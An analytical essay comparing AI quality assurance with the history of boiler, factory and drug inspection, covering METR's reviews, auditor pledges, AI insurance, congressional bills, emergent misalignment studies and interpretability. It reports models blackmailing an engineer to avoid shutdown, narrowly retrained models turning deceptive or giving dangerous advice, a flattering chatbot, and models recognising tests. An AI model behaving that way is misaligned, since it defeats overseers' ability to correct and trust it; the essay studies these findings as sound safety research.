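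The reviewers had seen examples that Anthropic kept out of the public report, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders see unpublished material.

METR's doubt about its own methods is more worrying. The inspector who passed the Brockton boiler had full access to it, but no known test could find the crack. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's models are seriously dangerous. If the review would catch the danger 30% of the time and never raise a false alarm, finding nothing lowers that chance only to about 15%. If it would catch the danger 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%.

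A verdict that relies on a model's limited abilities also goes out of date quickly. Boilers corrode over years, so a yearly inspection makes sense for them. But METR's review came out three months after the period it covered, and Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks that autumn.

Outside reviewers' access has depended on what companies agree to share. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided drafts with and without the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) summarised what the company had removed from the public version. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR went further and stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, none of the companies' redactions were important to its conclusions. This seems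 a sensible way to protect trade secrets, since readers learn whether the missing parts matter without learning what they are.

Outside review can also change what a company publishes. METR issued an original and an updated version of its May 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report similarly. But none of these reviews gave METR the power to stop a release, and a company that disliked its reviewer could decline to take part next time.

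### Who the auditor answers to

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each also promised to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by then. The minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, so a company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. The pledges are voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish.

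When a company chooses its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, as the steamboat inspectors who lived on owners' fees did. Underwriters Laboratories also took manufacturers' money, but it had reason to be strict because it needed the fire insurers' trust. The most important factor is whose trust the auditor needs to keep, and AI auditors do not yet have anyone like the fire insurers to satisfy.

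Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, argues for a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. OpenAI has also backed compulsory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Competition could just as easily make auditors lenient if companies can choose the easiest one. Holding verifiers accountable for outcomes also requires someone to count the harm done by the models they approved, which is difficult because some failures go unreported.

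Even an auditor with no financial tie to the AI companies may expect to work for one later. One writer of the Carnegie report on California's law has since moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI. This does not mean that either of them held back criticism. The field is small, and the companies want to hire the people who understand these models well enough to audit them.

### A trial of third-party assurance

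Outsiders can also help a company while it is still building a system. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow accounting's distinction between audits and assurance. They use "audit" to mean judging results, mostly after release and often to catch rule violations. Assurance also examines how people made the system, at several points along the way, and recommends improvements.

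Reviewers first use a chart showing who should be responsible for what at each stage. They then interview everyone involved, from managers and developers to the people the system affects, score the work against a list of good practices, and write a report with recommendations. Springfield's manufacturing inspectors had a similar role after 1944.

The researchers tried the method on a large private company's tool for labelling business documents and on a government agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with experience in assurance, auditing or governance. They found early evidence that the method was usable in both settings and could uncover problems specific to each system. They also found that reviewers needed to be flexible and that the timing of a review mattered.

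The evidence is thin because the researchers applied their own method, to two systems that were nothing like a general-purpose chatbot. Kim and colleagues also assume, as a widely accepted premise, that better procedures lead to better systems, a link that studies of ISO 9000 never established. The approach still seems promising for the thousands of organisations that build a single tool for a single job, where a reviewer can talk to everyone involved.

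### What insurers will cover

Boiler insurers inspected well when explosions were fairly frequent, had causes that inspectors could find, and cost no more than the insurers could pay. Many insurers have tried to avoid covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional clauses, effective January 2026, that exclude generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an exclusion for some of its policies that applies to almost any use of AI.

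Other companies began selling AI insurance in 2025. Armilla, a Canadian company, introduced a policy backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London that covers businesses whose AI tools perform worse than expected. The insurer assesses the tool first and pays if its performance falls below the original level, so it would not pay for a tool that was bad from the start and stayed that way. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in the United States with a plan much like Hartford's, combining a standard for AI agents, tests against that standard, and insurance.

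Small AI losses probably happen often enough for insurers to learn from them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, and businesses that use chatbots will have many similar disputes. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and they have only about five leading developers to compare, whereas Fitch could compare industries as different as sawmills and street railways.

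The cause of an AI failure is often harder to find than the cause of a boiler explosion. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the fault could lie with the developer's training, the instructions from the business using the agent, a tool it was connected to, or the customer's request. Running the agent again may give a different result. Boiler investigators could examine the wreckage, and even they often found no cause. Good logs might be better evidence than wreckage, but only if the business keeps them and lets the insurer see them.

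Insurers need losses to be limited, and AI meets this condition least well because many customers use the same model. Suppose 10,000 insured businesses each have a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects about 100 a year, costing $10 million, and will very rarely have to pay more than $13 million. If instead all the businesses use one model, and a fault in it hits all of them once in a hundred years, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer owes $1 billion in the bad year. Reinsurance would spread that loss less well than it spread boiler losses, because other insurers' customers may be using the same model.

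The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a bill before the US Congress, defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Brockton explosion would have exceeded the 50-person threshold on deaths alone.

Insurance looks workable for a business that uses AI for a narrow task, has a record of its error rate, and would lose a modest sum if something went wrong. It is much less likely to make leading AI developers prevent catastrophes. If an insurer covers only the first $50 million of a possible $1 billion loss, its incentive to inspect is based on the $50 million it could lose, not the full $1 billion.

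### Three proposals before Congress

An insurer could refuse to cover a dangerous boiler, but only a government could order the owner to shut it down. The two American steamboat laws suggest that it also matters who pays the inspectors and whether the law specifies what they must test, since only the 1852 law, which specified both, had a measurable effect.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for frontier AI that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

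| Proposal | Who would examine the models | How a release could be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | No advanced model could come out without approval |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

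The SAFE AI Act is closest to the steamboat law of 1852. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. Testing before internal use answers part of Korzekwa's objection that a test before release comes too late. Companies would also have to meet government safety standards. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), violations would bring civil penalties.

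The bill goes further than the boiler laws by letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI, limit how fast a company's models gain abilities or how much goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Massachusetts took longer, publishing its boiler rules three years after the Brockton explosion. But a boiler rule written in 1905 still fitted the boilers of 1908, while a rule written for today's AI models may not fit later ones. The proposal is still a discussion draft, and one of its three sponsors is a Republican.

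Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would license models, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A company could not release a model without approval, so delay would hurt the company and give it a strong reason to cooperate. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to act to stop a model, so delay would favour the company. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment, and it would have overridden new state laws on audits and incident reports, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. The revised version dropped the override.

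Any of these powers could have little effect if the regulator has too few staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on an earlier blueprint for regulation, warns that an approval requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release. If five developers all released models as fast as Google DeepMind did that autumn, the regulator would have to examine almost three a week. The institute also questions the plan to build a new industry of private assessors. It suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading companies to watch.

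That seems right for the largest developers. Private boiler inspection made sense partly because there were a hundred thousand boilers scattered across the country. Private assessors would be more useful for the many businesses that build products on the leading models.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harm would give a regulator's other rules consequences, as long as Congress does not exempt companies merely for following the rules. Liability could also strengthen the insurance market, as it did for boilers.

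### The cost to small firms

Heavy rules favour companies that can afford auditors and lawyers, as ASME's code favours large boiler makers. Such rules may therefore protect the companies they are meant to control. Article 17 of the EU AI Act addresses this by letting a company match its quality system to its size, though the system must still be strict enough to protect people.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act used thresholds to set different requirements for developers of different sizes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said it focused on only "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models. It would not apply to a start-up that uses someone else's model to write invoices.

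Choosing how to determine which developers need audits is difficult. Under an earlier draft, large developers would have needed audits twice a year, while smaller ones would only have had to publish a report with each release, notify the government of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid knowingly false statements. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* finds this prudent on the whole but notes that a heavily funded laboratory with no revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, could have counted as small. A threshold based on the computing power used to train a model would catch such a laboratory but miss a dangerous model trained with little computing power.

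## Where does the comparison with factories fail?

Auditors will need a standard to compare a model with, whichever developers the law requires them to audit, and nobody has written one for chatbots that is comparable to the boiler code. AI differs from factory goods in several other ways. Older industries faced versions of most of these problems, so it is useful to ask how they coped and whether AI developers could do the same.

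### No drawing for good behaviour

A lock pin has few properties that matter, and a drawing can state nearly all of them. A chatbot has to behave well with anyone who asks it anything, and no document could list every situation it might face. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a long document about how the model should act and why, gives principles and examples instead. Developers therefore judge a model by tests, which stand in for a complete specification.

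Factories often had poor specifications too. For some M1 rifle parts, half failed their gauges, yet nearly all the finished rifles worked. The bad drawings did limited harm because everyone agreed on what a rifle was for, and anyone at Springfield could test one by firing it, without relying on the gauges. With AI, a test is often the only evidence of the quality it is meant to measure, so a misleading pass can go unnoticed.

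*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's own training. Earlier research had put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some of the models misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4 with invented dilemmas that resembled the test. About 10,000 examples in which the model declined to misbehave cut the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its values cut it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data of that kind cut it to about 1%.

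The problem almost disappeared on the test, but separate automated audits, which looked for other kinds of misbehaviour, did not show the same improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like these, almost never resorted to blackmail. In situations far from its training, however, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

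Shewhart's method of estimating a metal's strength from its hardness could go wrong in the same way. If a mill starts hardening only the surface to pass the hardness test, its bars will score better without being much stronger.

The team got a better result from training that looked nothing like the test. In these examples, a user faced the ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. With about 3 million tokens of them, the model matched the test score that had taken 85 million tokens of the invented dilemmas, and it did best overall on an older version of the audits. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, since the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1% when the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

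Developers can therefore learn more from tests they keep out of training, but those tests don't supply the missing specification. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits cover a finite list of faults and a score of zero does not rule out others. A model can also sometimes recognise a test, so its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

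Sound parts did not guarantee a sound lock, but a designer could usually work out why. Adding up the tolerances on the drawing shows the tightest and loosest fits before anyone cuts metal. The effects also stay close to their source, since a thick bolt jams in its own slot but doesn't affect the hinges. Emergent behaviour in an AI system is behaviour that its makers did not specify and could not predict from its parts or its training. Its effects can also spread, so changing how a model does one job can change how it does jobs that seem unrelated.

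Since 2025, researchers have closely studied one example, called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises the first experiment, in which Jan Betley and colleagues gave a language model extra training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. The model seems to have carried the apparent intent behind the code into other topics.

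The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Betley's team found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they selected, but in 6% on 48 questions they fixed in advance.

A larger study shows how much models differ. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, retrained eight models with published weights on each of 13 narrow sets of bad examples, which gave 104 retrained models. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out any test item from the subject of the training. Their score for each kind is

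(rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before),

which is the share of the remaining room for misbehaviour that the training used up. If a model deceived in 50% of its answers before and 70% after, it would score 0.4.

Averaged over all the datasets and behaviours, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306. The two newest models did best, with 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Model size made no clear difference. Training on the same prompts with good answers had almost no effect, so the bad answers were responsible.

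Newer models may still be vulnerable to this kind of retraining. The method adjusts only some of a model's weights, and it reaches fewer of the important ones in Qwen3.8-27B because of that model's unusual design, so its result may understate its vulnerability. Gemma-4-31B doesn't have that limitation, and its deception score rose by 0.425. Ministral-3-14B, at the other end of the results, also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. The researchers retrained each model only once per dataset and used other models as judges.

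Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *An Emergent Mirage*. They reproduced the effect by training a model on risky financial advice, then tried to reverse it with safe advice. Forty safe examples seemed to be enough, and the model even resisted a second round of bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the model no longer resisted the bad training. They used a single model, but their result is a good reason to distrust any quick fix. The narrow effect itself is real, since several groups have now produced it.

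The traditional way to find faults that appear only in the whole product is to test the whole product. Springfield did this when it shuffled the parts of ten M1s and fired the rebuilt rifles. Camargo makes the same point about software by comparing it to a car. Engineers can learn about the steel in the body by testing it, but they have to drive the assembled car on a proving ground to learn how it handles.

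A proving ground works because engineers know roughly which roads and weather the car will meet, whereas the harm from emergent misalignment can turn up anywhere. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, models retrained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most studies use, but they became more discriminatory, by 0.18 on the researchers' scale. Pairs of retrained models with identical rates of misaligned answers to those questions were often misaligned in different ways. In 68% of the pairs, at least one kind of misbehaviour differed by more than 0.20.

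Testing the whole model is still the right response, but the tests must cover many more conditions than those for a factory product. It may also become easier to know where to look. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow training could predict its alignment scores on particular questions afterwards. If that holds up, some of the behavior now called emergent is only hard to predict.

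### Looking for a cause without seeing inside

An engineer can see that a cutting tool is blunt, but nobody can look at a model's weights and see why it flatters people. This makes it harder to find the cause after a control chart gives a signal, which is the most valuable part of statistical quality control.

The objection applies more to the model than to what it makes. Camargo imagines a model that writes a division by zero into a university's enrolment program. Chance played a part in producing the line, but the line fails in the same way every time it runs. An engineer can find and remove it without knowing why the model wrote it.

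The Franklin Institute's work on steam boilers is the best precedent for studying faults in the model itself. Investigators could not see inside a boiler as it burst, so they changed one condition at a time and recorded the results, which was enough for many purposes.

AI developers can experiment in the same way. Kutasov and colleagues started with three possible reasons why Claude resorted to blackmail. Its safety training might have accidentally rewarded the wrong behavior. Training for other skills might have had a bad side effect. Or the safety training might have left gaps, so the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

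The experiments suggested that the safety training had gaps. More training of the usual kind improved the behaviour, which was evidence against the first two explanations. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training were tied to one character. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversations, while the test gave the model tools to act with. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations also helped, even though the model didn't need them there.

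This was respectable fault-finding, and nobody had to read the weights to do it. But it was slow and expensive compared with inspecting a cutting tool, because every trial meant training another model. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's smaller models, and the team still does not know why documents taught the constitution better than conversations did.

### What interpretability can show

Interpretability researchers try to make models less opaque by working out what the numbers inside them represent. Emergent misalignment has become one of their favourite test cases, and Nadaf's experiments on it are among the most ambitious.

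Nadaf had a model process the same answers twice, once with an introduction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an introduction that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Only the description changed, so any difference in the model's internal activity came from it. The differences formed a small set of patterns that was much the same across four unrelated subjects and existed before anyone had trained the model to misbehave.

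Nadaf then blocked these patterns throughout a course of narrow training. This reduced the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size had no effect. Adding the patterns to the original model, without any bad training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Together, these results are about as strong as this kind of evidence gets that the patterns cause the misalignment.

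But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so a developer could not use it to keep the useful part of some training and discard the rest. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the model's weights after the bad training, and all failed. All the results come from one model with 14 billion weights, small by current standards. At that size, one part of the original finding didn't hold either. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases, and those trained on the "security course" version gave slightly more, at 4.5% to 8.0%.

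Correcting a finished model by changing its internal activity has worked only partly on a larger one. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from Llama-3.3-70B from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers then pushed the model's internal activity towards a pattern linked with honesty. Its score on a separate honesty test rose above the original model's, but 20.8% or 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned, depending on the method. A company that checked only the honesty score would have missed the remaining misalignment.

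It is also unclear how far the internal evidence generalises. Models that researchers separately trained to misbehave show similar internal patterns, but according to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), this does not establish whether the same components cause the behaviour in each. Rao and colleagues found that some internal changes that earlier work treated as signs of the fault did not reliably accompany it.

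As a quality assurance tool, interpretability in late 2026 most resembles early tests for cracks in metal. It can find some faults of known kinds and sometimes confirm a cause, which is an advance on guessing. It cannot certify that a model has no other faults, and nobody knows how many kinds of fault there are.

### Drugs that nobody can test one by one

Some industries assure the quality of goods that inspectors can't test without ruining them. To find out whether a bottle of fluid for injection is sterile, a laboratory has to open it, which makes it unusable. Testing a few bottles gives little information about the rest. If one in a thousand is contaminated, a sample of 20 has about a 2% chance of including a bad one.

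In the 1970s, a series of contamination incidents involving large bottles of injectable fluids led regulators and manufacturers to pay more attention to the manufacturing process, according to GaBI Online's *Quality by design in biomanufacturing* (2012). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on validating these processes in 1987 and replaced it in 2011. The newer guidance, *Process Validation*, states that inspecting or testing the product cannot adequately assure quality, which has to come from the design. A manufacturer must therefore collect evidence that its process can consistently deliver a good product.

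The guidance divides the work into three stages. First, the manufacturer designs the process using what it learned in development. Second, it tests whether the process as built can repeat its results at commercial scale. Third, for as long as production continues, it collects data to show that the process remains under control. Throughout, it should understand where variation comes from, how much there is, and how it affects the product.

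This looks like a promising model for AI, and Camargo applies the principle to software. A developer could document its training data, control who changes the training program, qualify each stage and monitor the results. Much of this would be worth doing, and the standards for company procedures already include some of it.

Validation gives confidence that drugs are sterile because scientists know how the process sterilizes them. Suppose steam at 121°C kills 90% of the remaining spores of a hardy bacterium every 1.5 minutes, which is a realistic figure. Fifteen minutes of steam then cuts the number of spores tenfold ten times. A bottle that started with 10,000 spores would have about a one-in-a-million chance of still containing a live one. The manufacturer needs to show only that the coldest bottle in the load spent fifteen minutes at 121°C, and doesn't have to test a million bottles.

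Nobody has an equivalent law for training. A developer can record that a model was trained on 85 million tokens of good examples, but can't calculate from this how often the model will misbehave in a situation the examples left out. The FDA warns that manufacturers who focus on qualifying a process without understanding it may not achieve adequate assurance. ISPE, a professional association for pharmaceutical engineers, reports that validating older drugs remains difficult where the science, the understanding of the process or the data are lacking. AI developers face this difficulty with every model.

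The drug industry shows that a product can be trustworthy even if nobody can inspect it, as long as somebody understands the process that made it good. The opacity of AI models would be a much smaller problem if training were as predictable as steam sterilization.

### One fault in every copy

Copies of a model share any fault in its weights, just as lap-seam boilers all had the same weakness. But the boilers differed in age, pressure and care, so they failed at different times, and each explosion warned the owners of the rest. Identical models give less warning, because if a news event leads a million people to ask the same question in one afternoon, a single fault can mislead a large share of them by evening.

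Exact copies are also quick to repair, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew its flattering model. But a replacement is also a set of identical copies, so it can spread a new fault just as quickly, and the flattering model was itself an update. A company can reduce this risk by giving a new version to a small share of its users first, which restores some of the early warning that makers got when their goods varied. If 1% of users try the new version for a week, a serious fault will affect about a hundredth as many people, provided that somebody recognises it as a fault. That may not happen if users like the fault, as OpenAI's trial users liked the flattery.

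Once a developer publishes a model's weights, customers can retrain their copies, so the copies may no longer be identical. All eight models in Domingues and colleagues' experiments had published weights. A developer who tested the original model would have found nothing wrong with it, just as a boiler maker would have found nothing wrong with a sound boiler whose owner later weighted the safety valve.

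### When the product changes the factory

Statistical methods need a process that stays stable long enough to measure, and AI companies keep changing theirs. Drug makers also change their materials, equipment, staff and procedures, and the FDA expects them to keep the process under control as they do. They can check each change against the same requirements as before, because the drug is supposed to stay the same. An AI company, however, changes its process to get a different product. Each new model should be able to do things the last one could not, so some of the old tests are no longer very informative, and some of the tests it needs do not exist yet.

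In AI, the product also helps to change the process that makes it. Machine shops, too, have long used their best lathes to make parts for better ones, but a machinist could check the new lathe's work against a standard of length that neither lathe had produced. At Anthropic, Claude writes code and training data for its successors and also helps evaluate them, so an outside standard matters even more.

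METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing so far to an outside measurement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and took no payment except free use of its models. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

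METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did in the 19 months before. The estimate is based on an index that combines many benchmarks, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed them. When METR included other developers' models, it fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

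Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

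Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of their own successors, could be less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. The index's range is too wide to support that forecast well, particularly since most of the tasks behind it have clear answers. The finding that AI is speeding up the work is much better supported.

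Even the safer finding makes quality assurance harder. At 1.9 times the old pace, a review published three months after its model is as far behind as one published nearly six months after would have been before. AI may also help most with work whose results are easy to check. If so, models will gain abilities faster than people learn to judge qualities that no benchmark captures, such as whether an answer is honest or a research plan is sensible.

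Outsiders cannot fully check METR's work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The worry is reasonable, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help rivals too. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even METR and Anthropic's own researchers could interpret much of the redacted evidence in more than one way.

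METR also examined what Anthropic had said about its own acceleration in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.
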